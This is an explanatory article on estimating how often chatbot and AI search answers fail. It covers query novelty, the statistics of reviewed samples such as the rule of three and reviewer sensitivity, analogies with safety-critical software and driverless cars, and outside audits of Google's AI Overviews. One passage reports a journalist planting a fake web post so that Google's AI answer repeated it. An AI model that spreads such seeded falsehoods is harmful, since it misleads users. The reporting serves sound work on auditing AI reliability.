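*On Caching Search Engine Query Results* cites a study by C. Silverstein and colleagues of a very large six-week log from AltaVista, an early search engine. In that log, different queries appeared an average of 3.97 times each, and 63.7% of them appeared only once. These one-off queries therefore made up 0.637 / 3.97, or 16%, of all searches. By the Good–Turing estimate, the next search after the six weeks had about a 16% chance of being new.

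The records that AOL released in 2006 give nearly the same result. The blog post *Caching in Search* counts just over 36 million queries in them, of which about 10 million were distinct. Mueller's 59% of "unique" queries must be a share of these distinct queries, because 59% of all searches would be 21 million one-off queries, more than twice the number of distinct queries. His figure therefore means about 5.9 million one-off queries, which is again 16% of searches.

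The match between these two estimates and Google's 15% is probably a coincidence, because Google's record is far larger and its rule for matching queries is unknown. The logs are more useful for estimating the exponent. Under Heaps' law, the current share of new queries is b times the average share since the log began, which means that b is the proportion of different queries that occur only once. In both logs, b is about 0.6, which gives an a of about 1.6. People who resubmit their own queries reduce the number that occur only once, so the true a may be lower.

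Google's steady share of new queries is harder to explain if the exponent is 1.6. Google's traffic roughly quadrupled after 2013, so a record covering the same number of days would hold about four times as many queries. With a = 1.1, the share of new queries would have fallen from 15% to about 13%, a change that might go unnoticed because Google gives the figure as "around 15%". With a = 1.6, it would have fallen to about 9%. A heavy tail alone can keep the share nearly constant only if the exponent is close to 1.

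### A changing world

The other explanation is that new things to ask about keep appearing. People start searching for a film only after it is announced, and for a minister only after he or she becomes known. SparkToro's *New Research* (2024), a marketing research company's analysis of Google searches, argues that events like these account for much of the 15%.

SparkToro had data on every search made in September 2024 on a panel of about 130,000 American devices. Of 1.05 million different queries, 612,981 occurred only once, but these made up just 2.2% of the month's searches. The Good–Turing method uses that share to estimate the chance that the panel's next search would be new to the panel, which was therefore about 2.2%. Google has a much longer record, so if people drew their queries from a fixed distribution, an even smaller share would be new to Google. SparkToro concluded that the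 long tail alone could not explain the 15% of searches reported as new to Google.

The logic is sound, but 2.2% seems too low. AOL's log was of similar size and held about ten times as many different queries. Google's suggestions, which steer people towards common wordings, and any cleaning of the data before SparkToro received them may each explain part of the difference. The panel was also American, while Google serves the whole world, so a month of the panel's searches is a poor guide to how often people ask something new in other countries and languages.

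SparkToro's explanation also depends on how Google counts new searches. Suppose a singer announces an album and a million people search for it that day in the same words. All million searches count as new if Google compares them only with searches from earlier days, but only the first does if Google compares each search with every earlier one. Events explain a large part of the 15% much more easily under the first rule, but Google's wording is consistent with both.

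Independent evidence supports the idea that new things arrive in bursts. *Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws are determined by the expansion* (2018) objects that deriving Heaps' law from Zipf's assumes an endless list of existing items, each with its own probability. If writers drew words at random from such a list, quadrupling the average number of different words in a text would double the variation between texts. In real texts, the variation roughly quadruples. The paper instead attributes novelty to the "adjacent possible", the things that become possible once something else exists. For instance, a new phone makes it possible to ask how to reset that phone, and then why the reset failed. The evidence comes from texts, but queries seem at least as likely to behave this way.

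Change can sometimes lower the share of new queries. In August 2024, new prompts on Arena fell sharply in a week when OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, because many visitors tested the update by asking how many r's are in "strawberry". The mix of requests can also shift gradually. Arena (2025) reports that hard prompts and coding prompts increased substantially over time. A set of answers that reviewers chose before such a shift would contain too few answers to either kind of prompt, even if it matched the traffic well at the time.

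Google's 15% figure doesn't show how much of the novelty comes from a heavy tail and how much from a changing world. A company with a dated log could separate the two by shuffling the log into random order. Shuffling spreads every event evenly over the whole period, so any new queries near the end of the shuffled log must come from the heavy tail. If the log in its true order has a higher share of new queries near the end, the difference is due to change. Change matters for review because it shrinks the share of traffic covered by verdicts on last year's queries every month, even if nobody changes the model. With a fixed distribution, that share would stay the same.

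### A library of approved answers

The most direct way to exploit repetition is to review answers to the most common queries in advance and serve those answers whenever the queries come up. The first entry in such a library covers the most traffic and each later one covers less, since under Zipf's law the entry at rank r adds only p(r). *Caching in Search* works out the coverage for the AOL log, and its percentages also give the average number of searches that each extra entry would have answered:

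| Most common queries in the library | Share of searches covered | Searches answered per entry added since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3% | 108,000 |
| 100 | 6% | 12,000 |
| 1,000 | 11% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 20% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 34% | 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 58% | 10 |

The remaining nine million or so different queries account for 42% of searches, an average of fewer than two searches each. Each tenfold increase in the library multiplies coverage by about 1.75, which corresponds to a Zipf exponent of about 0.75. That is much flatter than the 1.6 estimated from one-off queries, so no single exponent fits the whole log. A forecast for rare queries based on common ones may therefore be badly wrong.

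At two minutes an answer, Google's 10,000 raters could check a million answers in about three hours and twenty minutes. A library of checked answers would therefore take little time to build, but much of what it covers hardly needs review. The most common queries in the AOL log were "google", "ebay" and "yahoo", from people trying to reach another website. The most common searches in SparkToro's data similarly include YouTube, Gmail and Amazon. Among queries that SparkToro's panel made at least 100 times in 21 months, the top 10,000 made up 46% of searches. With SparkToro's estimate of the less common searches included, their share falls to about 28%.

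The AOL percentages are also too optimistic because they measure coverage on the same log that supplied the entries, while a real library has to answer future queries. Singh, Wang and colleagues at Apple tested this in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), using two public collections, one of about 60,000 chatbot prompts and one of about 150,000 search queries. They took the first fifth of each collection as history, grouped requests with the same meaning, and chose the smallest set of groups that covered 60% of that history. They then ran the remaining four-fifths through a semantic cache that stored one answer for each group.

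The library answered only 8.2% of the later chatbot prompts and 2.2% of the later searches, partly because the matching was strict. "Can my dog have honey?" and "What's the word on my dog having honey?" need the same answer but may fall below the matching threshold. Singh and colleagues added a check that ran in the background and approved such pairs for later use, which raised the shares to 19.4% and 8.6%. These higher shares assume a perfect checker, because the simulation took correct matches from the collections' own labels.

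That is still far below 60%. Some of the gap remains a matching problem, since the checker can approve a paraphrase only after it has come up once. But to cover 60% of a heavy-tailed history, a library may also have to include requests that came up once and never return. Singh and colleagues' histories were short, at about 12,000 and 30,000 requests, and a company with billions of past queries would choose its entries better. They had shuffled both collections, so change over time did not cause the gap, but a company with a live service would also have to deal with such change.

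Approved answers also go out of date. A price that is correct when a reviewer approves it on Monday may be wrong on Tuesday, even if the query and the model haven't changed. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) proposes a cache that reuses a whole answer only under its strictest limit on risk. For many queries about things that change, the cache treats the whole answer as too risky to reuse after 24 hours, even when the same web pages are still the right ones to consult. It also rejects a match if one query names something the other does not, such as the iPhone 16 Pro instead of the iPhone 16.

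Each entry therefore saves work only if people ask the question more than once before the answer expires. The millionth most common query in the AOL log came up five times in three months, or about once every 18 days. If its answer stayed valid for a week, reviewers would have to check it more than twice for each time someone asked. On a busier service, each query would come up more often, so more entries would be worth keeping. But below some rank, reviewing each answer as it came in would still take less work than keeping an approved one up to date.

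## What a reviewed sample can show about the answers nobody reads

An auditor who only wants to know how often a chatbot goes wrong does not need to match new queries with old ones. She can draw answers at random from current traffic and have people read them. Suppose they read 2,000 answers and find faults in 100. Her estimate of the failure rate is 5%, and the usual formula for its margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

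1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

where p is the failure rate in the sample and n is the number of answers read. The margin here is just under one percentage point, so the interval runs from about 4% to 6%. If she repeated the audit many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The formula has no term for the size of the traffic. Strictly it should have one, because a sample that covers much of the traffic leaves less to guess at. The correction is to multiply the margin by the square root of the share that nobody read, which makes a difference only for a small service:

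| Answers in the traffic | Share that reviewers read | Margin of error around 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20% | 0.85 points |
| 100,000 | 2% | 0.95 points |
| 1 million | 0.2% | 0.95 points |
| 2.6 billion | 0.00008% | 0.96 points |

On its safety page, the driverless taxi company Waymo makes a similar point with school exams. If 10 pupils in a class of 20 fail a test, the uncertainty in comparing the class's failure rate with that of other pupils is almost the same whether the others are a district of 1,000 or a state of 100,000. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the class's small size.

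New queries don't bias the estimate either. If 15% of queries are new, about 300 of the 2,000 sampled answers will be to new queries, and the auditor doesn't have to know which ones. If the chatbot handles new queries badly, her estimate of the overall fault rate will be higher. With access to the company's records, she could also separate the answers to new queries from the rest. She might find faults in 48 of the 300 (16%) and in 52 of the other 1,700 (3%). A random sample drawn in June includes questions people first ask that month, which someone writing a fixed set of test questions in January can't include.

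Human review can measure how often common faults occur, however much traffic a service gets. Fifty-six reviewers can read 10,000 answers in a day, which is enough to measure a 5% failure rate to within half a percentage point.

Estimating the fault rate in unread answers from a reviewed sample depends on every answer having the same chance of selection. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, say software tests must likewise be statistically representative of real use, and add that the same program can be much more reliable for one user than for another. Sampling whole conversations is convenient but makes the estimate less precise. If the auditor takes 100 conversations with 20 answers each, and faults tend to cluster within conversations with a correlation of 0.2, her 2,000 answers give only as much information as about 417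 independent ones. The margin of error grows from one percentage point to two. The estimate describes only the period she sampled, and extending it to next month takes further assumptions.

### When reviewers find nothing

A 5% failure rate is easy to measure because the sample contains plenty of failures. A more serious fault may be so rare that reviewers find none. Suppose they read n answers without finding one. If the true failure rate is p, each answer has a probability of 1 − p of being clean, and all n are clean with probability (1 − p)^n. The auditor wants the highest p that would still produce a clean sample 5% of the time:

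(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and drug regulators require it when a trial finds no case of a suspected side effect.

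After 3,000 clean answers, the auditor can be 95% confident that the fault affects fewer than one answer in 1,000. But one in 1,000 would be 2.6 million failures a day on a service that gives 2.6 billion answers. The work needed to lower that bound grows quickly, even if reviewers never make a mistake:

| Failure rate to rule out | Failures a day at that rate | Clean answers needed | Days of work for one reviewer |
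|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 million | 300 | 1.7 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 million | 3,000 | 17 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 26,000 | 300,000 | 1,700 |
| 1 in 10 million | 260 | 30 million | 167,000 |
| 1 in 2.6 billion | 1 | 7.8 billion | 43 million |

If 10,000 reviewers each checked 180 answers a day, they would need almost 12 years to review the number of answers in the last row. The company would have replaced the model by then.

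Bounding the failure rate at one a day takes three days' worth of answers because one clean day is weak evidence about the underlying rate. A fault that occurs once a day on average will be absent on 37% of days by chance. Perfect reviewers who read a whole day's traffic would know exactly how many failures there were that day, but they would still be uncertain about the underlying rate.

The upper bound of 3/n also applies only if reviewers find no failures in the sample. If they find one in 3,000 answers, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, or 4.1 million failures a day.

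These bounds are upper limits, not estimates. A chatbot with 3,000 clean answers may have no such fault at all, so a headline announcing 2.6 million failures a day would be false. Drug regulation has a similar problem when a side effect is discovered only after a drug goes on sale, because the guidance favours basing the side effect's official frequency on 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that this can make a side effect look more common than it is.

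### The same limit in aircraft software and driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to testing life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993), of NASA's Langley Research Center, considered a system allowed at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Its average time to failure would be about 10 billion hours, so testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see one failure. With 10,000 copies running continuously, they would still wait 114 years, and one failure is too few for a reliable estimate.

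Fixing each fault as it turns up does not solve this problem. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the expected time to the next failure. By the 130th failure, it was 70 times. Testing finds the frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time.

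A repair can also introduce a new fault, and Littlewood and Strigini see no way to become confident that it hasn't except to run the repaired program for a long time. Similarly, a chatbot auditor can't add clean answers from last month's model to those from this month's unless she has a reason to think the update didn't change the failure rate.

Littlewood and Strigini also approach the problem through Bayesian probability, which starts from a prior belief and updates it with evidence. For an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, the chance that a program will run for a further time t, after a time t₀ without failure, is

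t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 clean hours, the chance of another 1,000 clean hours is therefore 50%. The same formula gives a 50% chance that 3,000 clean answers will be followed by 3,000 more, and a chance of about one in 870,000 that they will be followed by 2.6 billion more.

In practice, everyone starts with some opinion, and a company knows how it trained a model and how similar models have behaved. Littlewood and Strigini accept that such knowledge counts, but calculate that it would have to supply nearly all the support for a claim of very high reliability. An observer who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim a typical time to failure of a million hours essentially has to believe that figure before the test begins. Such beliefs have a poor record. Strigini (2025) remarked in workshop slides, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, that the expensive analyses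 behind claims of extremely improbable accidents are "so often wrong".

Driverless cars are a more recent example. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, calculates how far they would have to drive to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the same calculation as the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to do this.

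That is the best case, in which nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock calculate that researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the death rate for human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars. Safer cars would take longer to measure because deaths would be rarer. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate is no worse than that of human drivers.

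Waymo's results fit this pattern. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It gives no separate comparison for fatal crashes, because the mileage is still too low for a statistically significant one. The total is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles, but their figure applies only to a fleet with no deaths, so the comparison is little help in judging whether Waymo has met their standard.

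A car company has to pay for every test mile, while ChatGPT produces 7.8 billion answers in three days of ordinary use. But a crash is usually obvious, and Waymo's cars detect collisions with their own sensors, while a wrong answer looks much like a right one until someone checks it. Butler and Finelli noted that testers have to establish whether each output is correct, and that this often takes longer than producing it.

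Faster computers later made it practical to run very long software tests in simulation. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say that the main doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether testers can trust the part of the test that decides if an output is correct. The same doubt applies when machine judges replace human reviewers. Littlewood and Strigini also reject the fixed numerical limits that other writers had attributed to them. The lowest failure rate one can demonstrate depends on the system and on how much testing someone is willing to pay for.

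### Faults that reviewers miss

So far the reviewers have been perfect. If a reviewer who meets a faulty answer marks it as faulty with probability s, her sensitivity, then a random answer gets a mark with probability s × p instead of p. Putting s × p into the earlier equation gives

p ≈ 3/(s × n)

If reviewers have a sensitivity of 50% and mark none of 3,000 answers as failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is one in 500, or 5.2 million failures a day. With a sensitivity of 10%, the bound is one in 100. If reviewers can't recognise a fault at all, their sensitivity to it is zero and no sample is large enough to limit how common it could be. An invented court case in a fluent legal answer might be such a fault for a reviewer who can't look it up.

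Kalra and Paddock make the same kind of correction to injury figures. Police recorded 77 injuries per 100 million miles, but one study suggests that 25% go unreported, so Kalra and Paddock also use an estimate of 103, which is 77 divided by 0.75.

The bound depends on s × n, the share of faults a reviewer catches times the number of answers she reads, so quick reading can be a better use of time than careful reading. Suppose a reviewer who spends two minutes on an answer catches 30% of faults, and one who spends ten minutes catches 90%. In a six-hour day, the quick reviewer reads 180 answers, equivalent to 54 perfectly checked ones. The careful reviewer reads 36, equivalent to about 32. But if the quick reviewer catches only 10% of faults, her 180 answers are equivalent to just 18. The auditor therefore needs to measure s for each reviewer, using answers with faults that someone has planted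 or confirmed in advance.

A second reviewer helps less than one might hope, because some faults are hard for everyone to catch. Two reviewers who each catch half the faults will together catch 75% if they miss faults independently, but only 50% if they miss exactly the same ones. Littlewood and Strigini describe this effect in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that makes one program fail is more likely to make the other fail too.

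Reviewers also mark some good answers as faulty. If one answer in 1,000 is faulty and reviewers wrongly mark 1% of the good ones, a sample of 10,000 would contain about ten real faults and 100 false alarms. False alarms are easier to correct than missed faults, because a specialist can recheck the 110 or so marked answers in a few days, while finding missed faults would mean reviewing most of the sample again.

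### Small groups and large harms

An overall failure rate may conceal a much higher rate in one part of the traffic. A language with 0.1% of the traffic contributes about ten answers to a random sample of 10,000. If reviewers find no failures in those ten, the upper bound on the failure rate for that language is still 26% at 95% confidence. (The rule of three would give 30%, but it is accurate only for samples of more than about 30.) On a service with 2.6 billion answers a day, a failure rate that high would mean about 670,000 wrong answers a day in that language, but would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

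Dividing the traffic further soon leaves very few reviewed answers in each group. Fifty languages and the 24 topics that Chatterji and colleagues used to classify ChatGPT messages make 1,200 combinations, so a sample of 10,000 answers averages about eight per combination.

Waymo reports no crashes with serious or fatal injuries in either Los Angeles or Atlanta, but the Atlanta record shows less because it covers far fewer miles. In Los Angeles, Waymo's cars had driven 67.1 million miles, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.045 such crashes per million miles, well below the human rate there of 0.15. In Atlanta, they had driven only 8.6 million miles, which gives an upper bound of 0.35, above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record alone therefore doesn't rule out that Waymo's cars drive no better than local drivers, although the results elsewhere make that unlikely.

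A sample can also give an accurate failure rate but a wrong estimate of the harm. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's answers contain a small mistake that wastes a dollar's worth of the user's time, and one answer in a million does $100,000 in damage. The small mistakes cost an average of 5 cents per answer, and the rare disasters cost 10 cents.

An auditor who samples 10,000 answers will find about 500 small mistakes, and her estimate of the failure rate will nearly always be accurate. In 99 audits out of 100, the sample will contain no disaster, and she will put the harm at 5 cents per answer, a third of the true figure. In the remaining audit, the sample will include a disaster, and her estimate will jump to about 10 dollars per answer, 67 times too high. If she repeated the audit endlessly, her harm estimates would average out to the true figure, but no single audit would come close to it.

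### Looking where faults are likely

Auditors can study small groups with stratified sampling, which divides the traffic into groups and samples each one separately. Suppose an auditor is worried about a language that makes up 0.1% of the traffic. She assigns 1,000 of her 10,000 reviews to that language and 9,000 to everything else. Her reviewers find 120 faulty answers in that language (12%) and 450 in the rest (5%).

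She can't just add up the faults, since 570 out of 10,000 would be 5.7% and the small language would count for far too much. She has to weight each group by its share of the traffic:

0.001 × 12% + 0.999 × 5% = 5.007%

The interval for the small language is now about 10% to 14%, whereas she could have learned very little from ten answers. Reviewing 9,000 answers from the rest of the traffic instead of 10,000 raises the margin of error there only from 0.43 to 0.45 points. But for the same precision in each of 200 languages, she would need 200,000 reviews.

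Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous dose of a medicine in one answer out of 100,000, or 26,000 times a day. A random sample of 10,000 answers would contain 0.1 of these on average, so an auditor would usually find none. With importance sampling, she gives each answer its own chance of selection, higher where she expects faults, and then weights each selected answer by 1 divided by that chance.

A filter can pick out answers that mention doses. Suppose it selects one answer in 1,000, or 2.6 million a day, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones. The auditor reviews 5,000 of the filtered answers and 5,000 of the others. Each filtered answer stands for 520 answers in the traffic, and each of the others for about 519,000. Among the filtered answers her reviewers should find about 45 dangerous doses, which gives an estimate of

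45 × 520 = 23,400 a day

with an interval of roughly 17,000 to 30,000. With the same number of reviews, she has turned an almost certain blank into a usable estimate.

The estimate leaves out the 2,600 dangerous answers a day that the filter misses. She has only a 0.5% chance of finding one among the 5,000 answers she reviews from outside the filter, and finding one would add 519,000 to her total. Concentrating on dose answers has also weakened her audit of everything else. If she finds no failures among those 5,000 answers, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 1.56 million failures a day outside the filter, twice the bound of 780,000 for all traffic that she would get from 10,000 random answers with no failures.

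That is worthwhile if she has picked the right place to look. But someone has to suspect wrong doses before anyone can build a filter for them. If the chatbot also gives dangerous advice about storing home-made preserves, and nobody has thought to look for it, those answers will be in the traffic she now samples less.

Common practice is also biased towards known faults. *AI Evals*, a guide whose writers have taught more than 5,000 engineers and product managers, recommends starting with about 100 varied records of user sessions. A person annotates at least 30 of them, then an AI agent searches the rest for more cases of the failures described so far. The work continues until new records show no new kinds of failure.

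This is sensible for a team that wants to find and fix its product's most common faults, but it is not evidence that few kinds of failure remain unseen. Even if 100 randomly chosen sessions in a row showed nothing new, by the rule of three, unseen kinds of failure could still affect up to 3% of sessions. Even that limit doesn't apply to the guide's sample, because its sessions are deliberately varied rather than chosen at random.

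A random sample gives some information about failures nobody has thought of. The Good–Turing method works for kinds of failure as well as for queries. Suppose reviewers read 10,000 random answers, sort the faults into 40 kinds, and find 12 of those kinds exactly once. The chance that the next answer will fail in a way they haven't yet seen is about 12 in 10,000, which would be about 3 million answers a day. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide up the faults, and it covers only faults they can recognise. It also doesn't show what the unseen failures are. But the auditor can use it to decide whether to keep some of her reviews for random answers.

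### What an audit report should state

Reports on medical trials often include a sentence such as "no serious adverse effects were seen". *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. A report on a chatbot should answer the equivalent questions without making readers ask. An invented audit for dangerous medical advice might state:

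| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Traffic sampled from | Answers to consumer accounts, 1 to 7 September, one version of the model |
| Sample | 10,000 answers, each with the same chance of selection |
| Exclusions | Deleted conversations and users under 18, together 8% of answers |
| Reviewer sensitivity | 60%, measured with 100 planted faults |
| Faults found | None |
| Lowest failure rate it could have detected | 1 in 2,000 |

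The last row comes from 3/(0.6 × 10,000). At a failure rate of one in 2,000, the audit had a 95% chance of finding at least one fault, and a smaller chance at lower rates. On a service that gives 2.6 billion answers a day, one in 2,000 would mean about 1.2 million dangerous answers a day in the traffic the audit covered. Separate figures for each language or age group would show where the sample was too small to detect even a high failure rate.

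The 60% sensitivity is itself an estimate, and with 100 planted faults its margin of error is about ten percentage points, so a cautious auditor would use 50% and report one in 1,700. Planted faults may also be easier to spot than real ones, which would make both figures too optimistic. If she used stratified or importance sampling, she would also have to report each answer's chance of selection, because nobody could check her weighting without it.

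If 8% of answers are excluded from review, the sample provides no evidence about them, however large it is. Even if the audit found no failures, it could not by itself rule out an overall failure rate of just over 8%, though few people would expect every excluded answer to be dangerous.

Waymo's safety page has many of the same items. It gives the miles driven in each area, states that the comparison leaves out freeways, and describes how Waymo adjusts human injury figures for unreported crashes. Researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations. But the data cover only pre-mapped urban roads, a constraint that analysts have pointed to, according to Quartz (2026). A chatbot company could publish the same kind of information about a reviewed sample without releasing any conversations, but outsiders would then have to trust its reviewers' verdicts.

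## Google's AI Overviews: failures after launch and two outside audits

Google does not appear to have published an audit report of this kind for AI Overviews. The public knows about their errors mostly from users who posted bad answers, from Google's replies, and from outsiders who ran thousands of searches and checked the answers.

### The launch in May 2024

Google announced in May 2024 that it was opening AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. People soon shared screenshots of absurd answers. One overview had relied on a satirical article about how many rocks to eat, and another suggested using glue to keep cheese on a pizza.

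About two weeks after the announcement, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, wrote in a company post that Google had tested the feature extensively before launch, with red-teaming, evaluations on samples of typical queries, and trials on a share of live traffic. But the launch brought millions of users with "many novel searches", she wrote, including some that made no sense and seemed designed to produce errors.

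These tests could easily have missed the question about rocks. A sample of typical queries leaves out odd ones by design, and no sample of past searches can include one that nobody has made. Trials on live traffic do include new searches, but no reviewer reads the answers. Red-teamers could have tested the question only if they had thought of it. The launch also changed what people asked. Reid said users were typing longer and more complex questions, and once the first screenshots had spread, other people had a reason to look for more errors.

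According to Reid, practically nobody had asked Google how many rocks to eat before the screenshots went viral. She told readers to check this on Google Trends, a public tool that shows how search interest in a topic changes. Few serious web pages discuss the question either, which makes it what Google calls a "data void". The satirical article also appeared on the website of a geological software company, and the overview linked to it there. Reid blamed sarcastic posts in discussion forums for answers like the one about glue.

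The question's novelty only partly explains the failure. The system treated a joke as advice, and a reviewer could have found that fault through any search that led to a satirical page. Rare searches probably expose it more often because there are fewer serious pages to outweigh the joke.

Google tried to fix the underlying fault as well as the individual answers. It made more than a dozen changes, which Reid said should also help with queries Google had not yet seen. Among other changes, Google got better at detecting nonsensical queries and withholding overviews from them, limited the use of satire, relied less on user posts that could give misleading advice, and restricted overviews on some health searches. Reid's post includes no test of these changes on new queries.

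Odd searches continued to produce errors. Within about a year of the launch, Straight Arrow News' *Users catch Google AI Overviews inventing fake facts* described overviews that made up definitions for random queries and linked to pages that did not support them. Thomas Germain, who co-hosts a BBC podcast, later filled a data void on purpose. He published a post about an imaginary hot-dog-eating championship in which he had beaten other technology journalists, and a day later Google ranked him first among them. A New York Times report, reprinted as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?* (2026), quotes Google's spokesperson Ned Adriance as saying that most such examples were "unrealistic searches that people wouldn't actually do". That may be true of the hot-dog search, but by Google's own figures, people make some 2 billion searches a day that nobody had made before.

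Reid's post is a company's account of its own mistakes, and outsiders can check little of it. For example, she said that many screenshots were fake, including some with dangerous answers about smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars. She encouraged anyone who saw one to run the search themselves. That can help spot a crude fake, but a new search can't show what Google displayed earlier, especially after a dozen changes to the system.

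The post gives two indications of how often overviews fail. Reid wrote that in Google's tests, overviews were "on par" in accuracy with featured snippets, the web page extracts that Google already displayed above some results, but she gave no accuracy rate for either. She also wrote that Google had found a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene content, so an ordinary factual mistake would not count. Because the figure is based on unique queries, a bad answer to a popular query counts once, however many people saw it.

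Reid also did not say how Google looked for violations. To support a rate that low with a random sample, reviewers would have to read about 21 million answers without finding a violation, which would take one person about 117,000 working days at 180 answers a day. She gave the rate just after mentioning user feedback and external reports, so it may count only the violations that came to Google's attention.

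### An audit with hard questions

At the request of the New York Times, the start-up Oumi tested AI Overviews in October 2025 and again in February 2026. It used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions with known answers that OpenAI compiled to test language models. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the overview and collected the passages it cited. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the overview with the known answer, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, checked whether the cited passages supported each claim.

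The Times reported that 85% of the overviews were accurate in October, when Google was using its Gemini 2 model, and 91% in February, after the switch to Gemini 3. One inaccurate overview said the Bob Marley Museum opened in 1987 instead of 1986. One of its sources, a Wikipedia page, gave both years.

The 91% comes from the February results, which covered 1,609 questions rather than 4,326 (Webb, 2026, *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*). Oumi kept an overview only if every citation pointed to a specific passage that its software could find. If the excluded overviews were wrong more often, 91% is too high. The usual formula gives a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but it assumes a random sample, and these questions were not a random sample even of SimpleQA.

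Oumi's repeated searches may also have made the results look worse. When Google showed no overview, Oumi's software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. Google says it shows overviews only where it has high confidence in their quality, so the retries may have collected answers that Google would have withheld from most people who searched once.

The most widely repeated finding, after the accuracy rate, was that more of the correct answers lacked full support from their sources after the switch to Gemini 3. The Times gave the share as 37% in October and 56% in February. Webb's breakdown shows that these numbers come from just 158 questions, the ones for which Oumi had usable results in both rounds:

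| Result for the same 158 questions | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 11% | 6% |
| Correct answer, every claim supported | 52% | 38% |
| Correct answer, at least one claim unsupported | 37% | 56% |

The 37% and 56% are shares of all 158 overviews. Among correct answers alone, the share with an unsupported claim rose from about 42% to about 60%. An increase that large is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 158 questions. The gain in accuracy on the same questions is much less certain because it amounts to about eight answers.

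"Correct" and "unsupported" also had narrow meanings in this audit. An overview counted as correct if it answered the question, even if it got something else wrong. A claim counted as unsupported if HallOumi++ did not find it in the cited passages, though it might have been true or appeared elsewhere on the page. People checked only a small sample of the machine verdicts.

Adriance said the study had "serious holes". He objected that SimpleQA contains wrong answers and "doesn't reflect what people are actually searching on Google". Google prefers its own version, which has fact-checked answers and about a quarter of the questions. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions differ by no more than about three percentage points. But three points would be a third of a 9% error rate, so this does not settle the objection.

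Google is clearly right that the questions are unrepresentative. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, OpenAI chose questions that at least one AI model had failed in a preliminary round, and intended them for models without internet access. The audit therefore doesn't show how often overviews are wrong in everyday use. The rate could well be lower than 9%, since most people ask easier questions. But ordinary searches also include vague requests and data voids, which a set of questions with short, known answers leaves out.

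### An audit with popular searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery of Washington University in St. Louis collected trending US searches from Google Trends each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026 and ran them through Google. They ran 55,393 searches, covering 32,608 different queries. An overview appeared for 13.7% of the searches. The rate was 64.7% for queries that began with a question word such as "how" or "is", and 9.5% for the rest.

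There was no list of correct answers for these searches, so the researchers compared each overview with the pages it cited. Grok 4.1, a language model from xAI, split the overviews into single factual claims, about 13 per overview, and looked for each claim in the full text of the cited pages. It gave every claim one of five verdicts:

| Verdict | Meaning | Share of 98,020 claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly supports the claim | 84.6% |
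| Vague | A cited page supports it in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages contradict each other | 1.4% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts the claim | 2.7% |
| Omitted | No cited page mentions it | 7.0% |

The 11.0% of claims that the paper calls unsupported are those with one of the last three verdicts. For instance, one overview said the Artemis II spacecraft would orbit the Moon, but its source said the craft would only loop around it.

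Two people rechecked 100 of Grok's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. The other two were too lenient. Grok rated nearly 83,000 claims "clear", but the recheck covered only 20 of them, so it gives only a rough estimate of how many unsupported claims Grok missed.

The university's summary, WashU (2026), says the 11% should be treated as an upper limit. The researchers could not collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, so a claim that came from one of them could look unsupported. If every doubtful claim in an overview that cited such a site was supported there, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. Some pages had also changed by the time the researchers saved them. In the climate category, which was largely weather forecasts, only 48% of claims matched their sources. These problems raise the measured rate, but Grok's leniency lowers it, so 11% is not a strict maximum.

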